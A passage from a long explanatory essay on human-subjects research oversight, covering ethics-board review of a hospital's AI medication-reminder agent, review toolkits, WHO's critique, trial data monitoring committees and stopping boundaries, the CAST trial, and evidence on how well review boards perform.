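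Fair selection mostly depends on who gets left out. A study that recruits only English speakers with new smartphones is easier to run, but the hospital learns little from it about its other patients. The board might ask the team to lend out phones, or to add Spanish speakers once it has tested the agent in Spanish. The team might have a good reason to exclude patients with dementia. If it includes them, they would need extra safeguards, such as a relative who can consent for them.

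The consent form should state plainly that the messages come from an AI system, that it can be wrong, and that nobody should rely on it in an emergency. Patients need to know whether the company that supplies the model can read or keep their messages. The MRCT Center also wants them to understand that researchers cannot remove data already incorporated into an algorithm, even if the patient withdraws. The board could avoid this problem by forbidding the company to train on the messages.

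To protect privacy, the board might insist that the texts never name the drug, because other people can read messages on a locked phone. It could also ask a nurse to read every conversation in the first two weeks and a sample after that, and require the team to pause the agent if dangerous answers exceed an agreed number. If a federal agency funds the study, the study counts as a clinical trial, and one version of the consent form must eventually be posted on a public website.

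It is harder to decide whether a patient's relatives are human subjects. Suppose a patient is silent for two days and the agent texts his daughter to ask if he is all right. If the researchers record only what she says about her father, she is probably not a human subject, because the information is about him. If they also analyze how quickly she answers or how burdened she feels, she is a subject, and they need her consent or a waiver.

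The board can help protect the daughter whether or not she is a subject. The text might reveal her father's condition to her, which is a risk to him, so the board can require his permission for each person the agent may contact. It can also ask the team to get the daughter's agreement before the study starts, limit the number of messages, and give her a way to stop them. These conditions are sensible, but the criteria do not clearly require them if she is not a subject.

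The same test applies to the nurse at the clinic. She is a subject only if the team studies how she handles the agent's messages. Either way, alerts from 200 patients could overwhelm her and make her miss an important one, which would put patients at risk. The board can therefore require a limit on alerts or ask the clinic to agree to the extra work.

In both cases the board protects the third person mainly through the patient. It could do little for a stranger whom the agent texted by mistake, beyond requiring the team to prevent and report such errors.

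### New tools for reviewing AI

The toolkit came out in June 2025. The MRCT Center, a clinical trials research center linked to Harvard, wrote it with WCG, a company that runs review boards for a fee. Their task force included people from universities, hospitals, drug companies, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research.

The review starts with seven questions. The first three are whether the project is research, whether it involves human participants, and whether the AI is being tested or only helps to run the study. The next two are what the researchers know about the algorithm and whether anyone has analyzed its risks. The last two are the familiar questions about exemptions and minimal risk. Longer sets of questions then cover matters such as human oversight, bias and consent. Reviewers can also ask whether someone could link the data back to a person, which is a better question than whether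 names have been removed.

One of the toolkit's consent questions goes beyond the regulations. Even if a study qualifies for a waiver of consent, reviewers should consider whether the use of AI is a reason to ask for consent anyway. But the toolkit has no question about people outside the study whom an AI system might contact, so a board that followed it closely could examine the medication agent in detail without considering the daughter.

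The toolkit sorts projects into three stages, discovery, translation and deployment, and credits them to a 2024 paper by Eto and two colleagues. The University of Washington uses the same stages. In discovery, researchers develop an algorithm, usually from existing data, so the board concentrates on where the data came from and whether people agreed to its use. In translation, they test how accurate and reliable the algorithm is. In deployment, they use it on participants, and it may affect their diagnosis or treatment. The board then looks most closely at safety and human supervision.

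Eto and colleagues present the 2026 version of this framework as a way to match oversight to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. They argue that ordinary boards struggle to keep up because AI development is iterative. The stages help because a board doesn't have to settle every question about a finished product when the researchers have only a dataset. But a team that retrains a deployed model is in a sense back in discovery, so the board still needs a rule for when to review a project again.

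The term "deployment" can also mislead, because in the toolkit it means using a tested system within a study, roughly like the last phase of a drug trial. A company releases an agent to the public after that, when the review board has usually finished its work.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried a simpler approach. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes eight extra questions for applications that involve AI. Researchers must explain, for example, whether their training data represent the people the tool is for, what the tool will decide or recommend, and whether volunteers will know about it. They must also classify the AI as informing human decisions, driving decisions under human oversight, or acting with no oversight.

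The department piloted the questions in Washington, Kansas City, Tampa and Long Beach. In Kansas City, seven AI studies had gone through review, four of them with the new questions. Reviewers liked the questions, and one said they "helped us ask the right questions". Makridis and colleagues, who all worked for the department whose questions they were assessing, also report that the questions made review faster. However, they give no review times and do not compare the four studies with the other three.

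Their main example is a proposed study of a blood test for lung cancer. The names of both the sponsor and the project included "AI", but the application did not make clear whether the test used any. The board asked, and after several rounds of correspondence learned that the sponsor had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the study also closed. The questions usefully exposed a muddled application, but the case shows little about whether they would help a board catch a dangerous AI system, because the study didn't involve an AI system.

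### WHO's account of where review falls short

The WHO report is broader and less optimistic. When WHO (2026) released it on September 21, the organization said it offers recommendations to researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. The report covers health research that uses AI to analyze data or run studies, or that tests AI tools.

WHO thinks AI research is harder to review than older medical research. A new drug can take a decade or more to reach patients, while an AI product can follow the research in as little as 12 months, so there is less time to notice a mistake. AI tools are also easy to use, and many of the people using them have no training in research ethics. Some do not realize they are doing research on people.

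It first criticizes the committees for examining research too early. They decide before a study begins, but bias in a model may appear only near the end, and researchers often think of new uses for a dataset along the way. Continuing review could catch these problems, but WHO says committees often neglect it because they lack resources. In the United States, the rule is partly responsible, because studies that get expedited review normally don't get continuing review, and SACHRP expected much of the AI research on private data to be expedited.

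Consent has the same timing problem, because participants cannot agree to a risk that nobody discovers until the study is over. For online research, WHO suggests partial substitutes for consent, such as announcing that data collection is under way and letting people opt out. It notes that a bot that talks to users is intrusive, but that users may be able to block it.

The second criticism is that committees lack expertise, training and support. WHO describes a study like the depression example above, in which researchers planned to record 25 adolescents in psychiatric treatment and have a company analyze their voices. The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who could use the recordings and for how long, and whether the algorithm might retain identifying data. WHO lists other questions the committee could have asked, including whether any evidence supported the hypothesis, whether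 25 people were enough, and how the researchers would make sure that such vulnerable teenagers really consented. A committee does not need to know much about AI to ask those questions, so technical training alone would not have solved the problem.

WHO's third concern is that committees may never see research by private companies. Even when a company asks for review, a committee may decide that the work is quality control and outside its remit. Some companies use in-house or commercial committees, which WHO says can be a poor substitute for independent ones. It also cites a project in which Britain's National Health Service gave DeepMind identifiable patient records without explicit consent. Both organizations claimed that consent was implied, and no ethics committee approved the project.

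An American company that sells electronic health records used its own patient records to build a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quickly released it to hospitals. Independent researchers later found that the tool missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising an alert for nearly one in five hospitalized patients. The company disputed this but eventually released a new version. A review board might not have spotted the weakness in advance, but it could have asked for a test in other hospitals before doctors started to rely on the tool.

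When a company runs a social media experiment in many countries at once, with no local hospital or university involved, it is unclear which committee should review it. If several committees review it, they may give conflicting instructions. WHO points to joint reviews as a possible answer but accepts that a review in every country may not be feasible.

Another unsettled case is the low-paid online workers who label data for AI. WHO draws on a proposal to treat them as research participants when researchers study the workers themselves, but not when they only do work that a member of the research team might otherwise do. Even when they aren't participants, someone should check their pay and what they have to read, since some spend their days filtering out violent material.

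These criticisms rest on expert judgment and a handful of cases. WHO does not measure how often committees miss something or how many company studies escape review, and it often says only that committees "may" have a problem. The criticism about timing is the best supported, because it follows from how the system works. The criticism about companies also fits what happened with Facebook.

WHO warns that the volume of AI research could overwhelm review committees if their mandate grew. It discusses one option, copying the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, so that committees would scrutinize the riskiest projects and the rest would get a quicker check. It also wants funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to health data to share the work. Most of these bodies have some leverage because researchers need money, data or somewhere to publish. Someone who releases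 an agent on the internet may need none of those, but does need a model, which often comes from a provider that could set its own conditions.

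## Boards that watch a trial while it runs

In medicine, a safety monitoring board can respond to harms that emerge during a trial, which partly addresses WHO's complaint that review committees decide too early.

The current American advice on these boards is the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). A 2024 draft would replace it, but in July 2026 the FDA's website still described the draft as not final and not in effect. The two documents agree on most points, and neither is binding.

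### When a trial needs a board

Every trial needs a plan for keeping its patients safe, but most don't need a board. In the 2006 guidance, the FDA generally recommends a board for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. Other good reasons to have one include earlier signs that the treatment is toxic, an invasive procedure, and especially vulnerable patients, such as children or the terminally ill. A short trial of a headache pill usually doesn't need a board, and neither does the first small test of a new drug unless it is unusually risky.

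A trial must also last long enough for its board to affect it. If a trial takes only three weeks, the last patient may finish treatment before the board meets. The sponsor can plan pauses in enrollment so that the board sees how the first patients did before more join.

Boards have become more common since 2006, including in fairly small trials and in trials for rare diseases. Funders have encouraged this. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had a policy on monitoring clinical trials since 1998. NIH (2026) announced that it would modernize the policy because study designs and monitoring practices had changed.

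NIH released its draft on November 2, 2026, and is taking comments until January 6, 2027. CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy* says the draft would extend the monitoring requirements to all the clinical research NIH supports, almost two thirds of which consists of studies other than trials. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan, based on its risks, before work with human subjects began, but a monitoring plan is not the same as a board. NIH mentions machine learning among the newer kinds of research that the old policy did not anticipate.

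### Members and charter

A board can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who know the disease, and at least one member should be a statistician who can analyze a trial that is still running. The board for a risky trial may also include an ethicist. Some boards include a person with the disease or a close relative of one. This person is generally not a patient in the trial, because a patient might behave differently after seeing the results.

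The sponsor usually chooses and pays a board's members, so hardly any board is completely independent. The FDA treats independence as a matter of degree. Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond their pay for serving on the board, and the 2024 draft guidance extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. The trial's own investigators should not serve, and people with strong views about the treatment are usually poor choices. But a very strict rule would exclude most people who know about the drug.

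The board works under a written charter, which either the sponsor or the board can draft and both must accept. The charter sets out when the board will meet, which data it will see, who can attend, how many members make a quorum, and how to handle conflicts of interest. It also describes the planned analyses and the recommendations the board may make. The FDA wants the members to agree to the charter before anyone analyzes the results by group, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. Otherwise critics could suspect the board of choosing its rules to fit the results.

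### Why only the board sees the comparison

Meetings typically have two parts. In the open session, the sponsor's representatives can discuss enrollment, dropouts and late data with the board, using figures that combine all the treatment groups. In the closed session, the board looks at each group's results with the statistician who prepared them. That statistician should have no part in running the trial.

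Nobody else sees the early results, because they can change how people behave. Investigators who knew that a drug was doing better might recruit different patients or watch some of them more closely. A sponsor who knew that more patients were dying on its drug could switch the trial's main outcome from deaths to hospital stays, and readers could not tell whether the results had motivated the change. A sponsor who has not seen the comparison can still change the trial for good reasons, such as new findings from another trial.

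The FDA recommends that board members know which group is getting the drug, because they have to weigh its harms against its benefits. Some people think the board should see only "group A" and "group B". The printed report can still use codes in case someone loses a copy.

### Who decides

The board usually recommends that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding high-risk patients, pausing enrollment, or ending the trial. If it finds a new danger, it may want the investigators to tell the patients and ask for their consent again.

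The recommendation goes to the sponsor, or to a steering committee that runs the trial on the sponsor's behalf. The FDA's draft lets the sponsor make the final decision on whether to stop the trial, but the sponsor can't easily hide a warning. The sponsor must investigate whether the finding behind a safety recommendation requires a report to the FDA. Investigators must also pass significant new information to their review boards, and a review board can act on the recommendation at its own hospital even if the sponsor does not.

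### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, and the board counts deaths. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to fall in either group, as if someone had tossed a coin. After *n* deaths, the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of √*n*, so gaps much bigger than that are rare. Statisticians therefore divide the gap by its standard deviation:

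*Z* = (deaths in one group − deaths in the other) / √(total deaths)

For the 26-to-4 split of heart attacks in the first section, *Z* is 22/√30, or about 4.0. If the drug does nothing, *Z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally call a result beyond those limits statistically significant.

The 5 percent is correct if the board looks once, at the end. If it also looks earlier and stops whenever *Z* passes 1.96, a useless drug gets several chances to look good or bad by luck. With five looks at separate sets of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

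The real figure is lower because each look includes all the deaths counted at earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. With equally spaced looks, the correlation between *Z* at look *j* and at a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.71 for the first two looks and 0.89 for the last two of five. Allowing for this, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance of a false alarm rises to about 8 percent with two looks, 14 percent with five and 19 percent with ten. The chance approaches 100 percent as the number of looks keeps increasing.

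### Three stopping boundaries

The remedy is to require a higher *Z* at some or all of the looks, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays near 5 percent. The three best-known stopping rules do this differently. The table gives each rule's threshold at each of five looks in a trial that will end after 100 deaths, with the most even split of deaths that would cross it in brackets.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
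|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.41 (16–4) | 4.56 (impossible) | 3.29 (18–2) |
| 2 | 40 | 2.41 (28–12) | 3.23 (31–9) | 3.29 (31–9) |
| 3 | 60 | 2.41 (40–20) | 2.63 (41–19) | 3.29 (43–17) |
| 4 | 80 | 2.41 (51–29) | 2.28 (51–29) | 3.29 (55–25) |
| 5 | 100 | 2.41 (63–37) | 2.04 (61–39) | 1.96 (60–40) |

Stuart Pocock's rule, from 1977, uses the same threshold at every look. This makes early stopping fairly easy, but the final result must meet a stricter threshold than in a trial with a single look. If 100 deaths split 62 to 38, *Z* is 2.40, which would be convincing in a single-look trial but narrowly misses Pocock's threshold.

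The rule Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 requires, in this example, a gap of more than 20.4 deaths at every look. A gap that large is impossible after 20 deaths, even if all of them are in one group, but it becomes easier to reach as deaths accumulate. The final threshold is close to the ordinary 1.96, so looking early makes the final test only slightly stricter, which is a large part of the rule's appeal.

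The Haybittle–Peto rule is the simplest. The board stops the trial early only if a result at least as extreme would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The final analysis uses the ordinary threshold. Together, the four early analyses add at most 0.4 percentage points to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

A board can't always meet after exactly every 20 deaths, because deaths occur unevenly and a worried board may want an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets showed how to handle this by spreading the 5 percent risk of a false positive over the trial. A formula fixed in advance determines how much of that risk the board may have used by any point, and each new threshold depends on how much remains. A version that imitates O'Brien–Fleming uses well under one of the five percentage points by the halfway mark.

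A board can also stop a trial for futility, meaning that the trial has almost no chance of showing a benefit. If the deaths stand at 40 to 40 at the fourth look, even 20 more deaths in the placebo group would not satisfy the O'Brien–Fleming rule. Continuing the trial would expose more patients to the drug with almost no chance of showing that it works.

All these boundaries are guides, and the FDA expects boards to use judgment. A board might see enough evidence of benefit to stop but continue because a worrying side effect has appeared. Stopping for benefit before the results reach the boundary is harder to defend, because the trial then loses its protection against finding a benefit that isn't real.

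### Why harm needs less proof

The FDA considers it usually appropriate to stop a trial for harm on less rigorous proof than for benefit. For example, a board could use O'Brien–Fleming for benefit and Pocock for harm. At the first look in the table, it would then recommend stopping if 16 of the 20 deaths were in the drug group, but not if 16 were in the placebo group.

A board can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to stop one for benefit, mainly because some mistakes do more damage than others. If it stops a good drug by mistake, future patients may lose a useful treatment, though someone can test it again. If it lets a harmful drug continue, patients who volunteered for the trial may die. Wrongly finding a benefit is also worse than wrongly stopping for harm, because doctors may then prescribe a useless drug to millions of people. And patients did not agree to stay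 in the trial until enough of them had died to prove the harm beyond doubt.

Sometimes a board should still wait for stronger evidence of harm. If a drug seems to prevent heart attacks but may cause bleeding, the board needs a fairly precise estimate of the bleeding to judge whether the benefit outweighs the risk. It should also account for how many side effects it is checking. If it tests 20 unrelated ones at the 5 percent level, it has about a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

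### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably expecting this to save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether it did.

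Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra heartbeats subsided were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo for the main comparison. The trial therefore tested the drugs on people they seemed to help. The investigators were so confident that they planned to test only for benefit, but the safety monitoring board added a boundary for harm.

The board saw early results in 1988, with the groups identified only by code, and let the trial continue. By its meeting in April 1989, the results were much clearer. The investigators published the figures that August in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking the drugs encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a matching placebo. Cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, totaled 33 in the drug group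 and 9 in the placebo group.

The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute stopped them. For all deaths, *Z* is 34/√78, or about 3.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in five thousand trials. Yet a board that applied the O'Brien–Fleming rule equally to harm and benefit would not have stopped at the first of five looks, because the threshold there is 4.56. This is a good argument for treating harm and benefit differently.

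No doctor could have noticed the danger from individual cases. About 5 percent of the patients in the two groups had died, which was unsurprising among people recovering from heart attacks. A doctor with ten patients in the trial would probably have seen one death or none. The doctor would also have seen heart recordings that showed the drugs working as intended.

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

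### Does early stopping exaggerate the results?

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it, even when everyone follows the rules, because they tend to stop when chance has made the treatment look especially good. Suppose a drug really prevents a quarter of deaths. Under Pocock's rule, a trial can stop for benefit after 20 deaths only if at most 4 of them were among patients on the drug. If it stops then, the estimated reduction in deaths will be at least three quarters, which is at least three times the true figure.

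To look for this effect in real trials, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not (*JAMA*, 2010). On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment prevented 20 percent of deaths, the stopped trials would typically have found about 43 percent. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events.

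Defenders of early stopping reply that this comparison is unfair. The trials that ran to the end include those in which chance made the treatment look worse than it was, so they probably underestimate the benefit. Combining them with the trials that stopped early should give about the right answer. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn also calculated in 2009 that the exaggeration is small when a trial uses a suitable stopping boundary and runs at least halfway before stopping.

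The reply is mostly right about the average, but it doesn't help much if the only trial of a drug stopped after 20 deaths. A trial that stops early also provides less information about side effects and how long the benefit lasts, and the FDA asks boards and sponsors to consider both before stopping for benefit. This is another reason to prefer boundaries that make very early stopping difficult.

The objection matters less when a trial stops for harm, because the board has to know whether the drug is killing people, and the exact number is less urgent. In CAST, the estimate also changed little. In their fuller 1991 report, the investigators counted 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo. The death rate was still about two and a half times as high on the drugs, though most of these patients had been in the earlier analysis too.

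### What monitoring requires

The CAST board had a clearly defined outcome, since doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. The hospital testing the medication agent in the previous section would have to decide in advance what counts as a dangerous answer. Otherwise the people monitoring the trial would end up arguing about individual text messages. They should also look for harms nobody predicted, but they would need to sort those into categories before counting them.

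A board needs to know how many people have received the treatment. Fifty-six deaths among 730 patients are alarming, but among 73,000 they might be fewer than expected. There must also be enough patients to reveal a difference between groups. Suppose four of the 100 patients using the medication agent go to the hospital, compared with one of the 100 getting ordinary reminders. *Z* is only 1.3, so the board could not tell whether the agent caused the difference.

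It usually needs a comparison group as well. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, a trade association for medical device makers complained that the FDA's 2024 draft overlooked trials without one. The draft does mention such trials briefly, and the FDA suggests they could use data from past patients for comparison. This comparison is weaker because past patients may have been sicker or had worse care.

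Some harms are so distinctive that a single case is enough to indicate a problem. The FDA's example is Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a rare and dangerous skin reaction that drugs often cause. Likewise, if the medication agent told a patient to take ten pills at once, nobody would need a comparison group to know something had gone wrong.

Reports must also arrive promptly, because a board that meets in June with data from January can't protect people who joined in the spring. In American drug trials, sponsors must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within 7 days if it is fatal or life-threatening. The agency issued two final guidances on safety reporting on December 16, 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators*). These deadlines work because patients have regular contact with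 investigators, who must report what they learn.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the treatment. The CAST board could not do this itself, but the institute could instruct every clinic to stop, and the clinics knew which patients to call. The hospital could switch off the medication agent for all its patients at once, but nobody could switch off every copy of an agent that strangers were running on their own computers.

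## How well review boards perform

The safety board in the heart rhythm trial stopped two drugs that were killing patients. A review board can't show its benefit in this way, because when it blocks or changes a dangerous study, nobody learns how many people the original plan would have hurt.

Arguments about review boards often conflate three questions: whether boards prevent harm, whether they decide consistently, and how much time they take. There is good evidence that boards are inconsistent and fairly good evidence about how long they take, but very little about whether they achieve their purpose of preventing harm.

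### Whether boards prevent harm

Abbott and Grady's *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011) collected 43 studies of American boards. The studies covered topics such as how boards work, how long they take and how much their decisions vary, but included almost nothing on whether boards protect the people in research. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, by Nicholls and colleagues (2015), found a similar gap. Of the 198 papers it gathered, 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

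*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that neither HHS nor the FDA had assessed how well boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. A board is only one of several safeguards, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of a careful investigator or sponsor. When the agencies were revising the Common Rule, they considered a national database of injuries to research subjects, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be meaningful. A board that reviews cancer trials will record more deaths than one that reviews surveys, even if both protect people equally well.

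The indirect evidence is not very encouraging. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 board panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of reviews, but in half they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, which the approval criteria require. Members may have made this comparison privately before the meeting, but then their colleagues had no chance to disagree with it.

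Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, cites a study of the letters that ethics committees send to researchers. The objections in these letters indicate what harms the committees may have prevented, most of which were fairly minor.

Boards have also missed serious dangers. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of symptoms that included fever and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure participants knew about them. Individual cases like this can't be used to estimate how often boards fail.

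Defenders of boards can reasonably reply that boards deter dangerous research. A researcher who knows that a board will read her plan may drop the dangerous part before she submits it, or never propose the study. A board could therefore approve every application it received and still prevent a lot of harm. We can't tell from approval statistics whether boards have this effect.

Measuring how much boards deter bad studies would require comparing similar researchers with and without a board. Companies such as Facebook run experiments on people without board review, but they do different work and publish little of it. Comparing research before and after the 1974 law doesn't isolate the effect of boards either, because journal policies and researchers' attitudes also changed in those decades. Boards may also discourage good studies, and that effect is just as hard to measure.

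GAO suggested ways to get better evidence, such as sending boards mock applications with known ethical flaws or asking research participants whether they felt protected. HHS referred the question to its advisory committee, SACHRP. According to HHS, the committee recommended shared definitions, new measuring tools and grants to study the problem. HHS abolished the committee in 2025. In May 2026, GAO still listed all four of its 2023 recommendations as open.

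Evaluations elsewhere have mostly examined how committees operate. An independent evaluation of WHO's own ethics committee from 2018 to 2023 (WHO, 2025) concluded that the committee is critical to protecting participants, but found problems with timeliness, resources and monitoring. The committee reviews all research on people that WHO supports, so the evaluators had no unreviewed WHO studies for comparison. *An evaluation of university research ethics oversight in Islamic Republic of Iran* (Momeni, Yazdizadeh and colleagues, 2025) assessed committees in Tehran and also recommended better monitoring after approval and better handling of conflicts of interest.

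### The undercover test

GAO investigators sent a fake study plan to three commercial boards, which review studies for a fee and do not belong to the institution doing the research. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the investigators had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

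One board approved the plan unanimously. It asked for a simpler consent form and described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, which the board could have checked in a public database. The plan also mentioned animal tests, but the board never asked to see the results.

The other two boards did much better. One asked for the animal results, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions. The investigators could not answer questions like these and withdrew. A member of one board later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged license.

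The investigators also set up a fake board with a mailbox for an office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board, then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. At the time, three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 applications from institutions every month, and they did not check whether the information in them was true.

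Three boards are far too few to estimate how many would approve a bad study, and the investigators had picked boards that seemed to require less paperwork. But the test shows that a competent board can stop a dangerous plan by asking ordinary questions. It also shows why a few competent boards may not be enough, since a company that can choose its board only needs to find one that doesn't ask them. The board that approved the device later closed.

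### Commercial boards

Commercial boards matter more now than in 2009. GAO calculated that they reviewed 25 percent of American research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. The figures come from forms that investigators submit voluntarily, and the pandemic may have raised the 2021 share by disrupting research at universities and hospitals.

In 2021, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the drug research that commercial boards reviewed, or about 44 percent of all the drug research in the data. An AI company without a university partner would probably have to hire a commercial board if it wanted an outside committee to review an experiment.

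Boards run as businesses have a conflict of interest, because their customers want approval and can go elsewhere. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private investment made boards less attentive to possible harms. The companies say they keep the business separate from the reviewing. Some forbid board members to own shares in the company, and some keep sales staff out of board meetings. The Common Rule does not require any of these measures.

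Two commercial boards told GAO that they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, compared with about 18 weeks at two boards inside research institutions. Commercial boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, while a university board usually depends on professors with other jobs, so speed alone does not show that commercial boards are careless.

University boards have conflicts of interest too, because their institutions depend partly on research money and their members may consult for drug companies. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, cited by GAO, a quarter of those who reported a conflict had voted on a study it affected, which the Common Rule forbids.

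Inspections provide little evidence of whether commercial boards are better or worse than others. From 2010 to 2021, FDA inspectors gave their most serious rating in 7 percent of inspections of commercial boards and 4 percent of inspections overall. The most common faults were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which may have little to do with a board's judgment. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections completed about seven inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting all 1,641 organizations whose boards it oversaw would take it more than 200 years, and it has lost staff since.

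The FDA does far more inspections, but it found that commercial boards made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. Those commercial boards reviewed about half the research it regulates. According to GAO, the FDA now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years. The change is sensible because a mistake at one large company can affect trials across the country.

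### Whether boards decide consistently

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), the best-known study of review boards' consistency, was a by-product of other research. Green, Lowery and colleagues were studying how 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics treated high blood pressure. Their study was observational, so it did not change anyone's treatment. It needed approval at every site, and they recorded what happened when they applied.

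The team designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites expedited it, thirty-one sent it to the full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. At least one of the last two decisions was badly wrong, since the same study can't be both exempt from review and too dangerous to allow.

Three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 percent required any change to the study's procedures or substance. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. If a team wanted to test an AI agent, the model might be out of date before the last board replied.

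Other researchers have found that boards handle the same study differently. McWilliams and colleagues submitted a genetic study of cystic fibrosis to 31 American boards. Twenty-four gave it full review and seven gave it expedited review. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on two studies that went to 35 boards. Final decisions took between 0 and 139 days, with a median of 38.5.

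Boards also disagree about waiving consent, which matters for experiments that use agents on people without their knowledge. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* describes an international study of hospitals in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 60 sites with data, 44 had boards that authorized a waiver and 16 had boards that did not. Boards authorized a waiver at 82 percent of the sites that joined the study and 47 percent of those that did not, so strict boards may have kept some hospitals out.

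When boards disagree, the strict ones may be right. Hunter discusses a study whose authors complained that a New Zealand committee was overzealous, and points out that this committee may have been the only one to notice the risks. Some differences are also legitimate because state laws and patients vary. But Green's results are hard to explain that way, since the clinics all belonged to one federal department and were doing the same study.

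Most federally funded studies that run at more than one American site must now use a single review board. This prevents boards from contradicting one another over the same study. But that board can still be wrong, and there is no second board to catch what it misses. Two similar studies can also still get opposite decisions if they go to different boards.

### Delay and lives lost

The most direct burden of review is the time it takes. Green's team spent about 4,680 staff hours getting approvals. A 2019 RAND study found that full review took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards, according to GAO. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* found 52 studies with data on such burdens and concluded that boards vary in efficiency.

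Some of the delay occurs before boards receive an application. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one quality improvement study through 14 boards. Approval took 14 days on average, but local investigators had already taken 45 days to submit their applications. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules slowed the investigators, so the boards may be partly responsible for that delay too.

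Reviews can also get faster without being abolished. In Britain's combined review, an ethics committee and the medicines regulator assess certain trials together. The median time in 2025 was 29 days, against a target of 60, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025*.

Simon Whitney, a doctor with a law degree, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, think the main harm from review is deaths. They argue that some research finds treatments that save lives, so if review delays the research, people die who would otherwise have lived. In a 2011 article quoted by BioEdge, they wrote that "regulation that does more harm than good is itself unethical".

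They tried to put a number on the deaths, using a large trial from the 1980s called ISIS-2. It tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in people with suspected heart attacks, and the treatments worked very well. American researchers had to get full informed consent, while British researchers at the time did not, and recruitment was slower in the United States. Whitney and Schneider estimated the cost of the resulting delay as follows:

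Lives lost = 19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months × 75% uptake

Their estimate was 6,538, slightly less than the rounded percentage here gives. City Journal reports other estimates for the same trial, ranging from 3,600 to 10,000.

Hunter makes three objections. The first is that the delay came from asking for consent, which researchers should do whether or not a board requires it. This is mostly right, but it doesn't settle how much a doctor should explain to someone having a heart attack. A two-minute conversation respects the patient and delays the trial much less than a long form does. If a board insists on the long form, it can fairly be blamed for the extra delay.

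Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 is unrepresentative, because most trials don't find a treatment nearly as good, and delaying a useless drug causes no deaths. The average number of deaths from delay is therefore much lower than the ISIS-2 figure. But if only one trial in a hundred were as successful as ISIS-2, an eight-month delay to all of them would still cause an average of about 65 deaths per trial.

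His last objection is that researchers do other work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes. I think this objection, as usually stated, is the weakest of the three, because the timing of results matters as well as their number.

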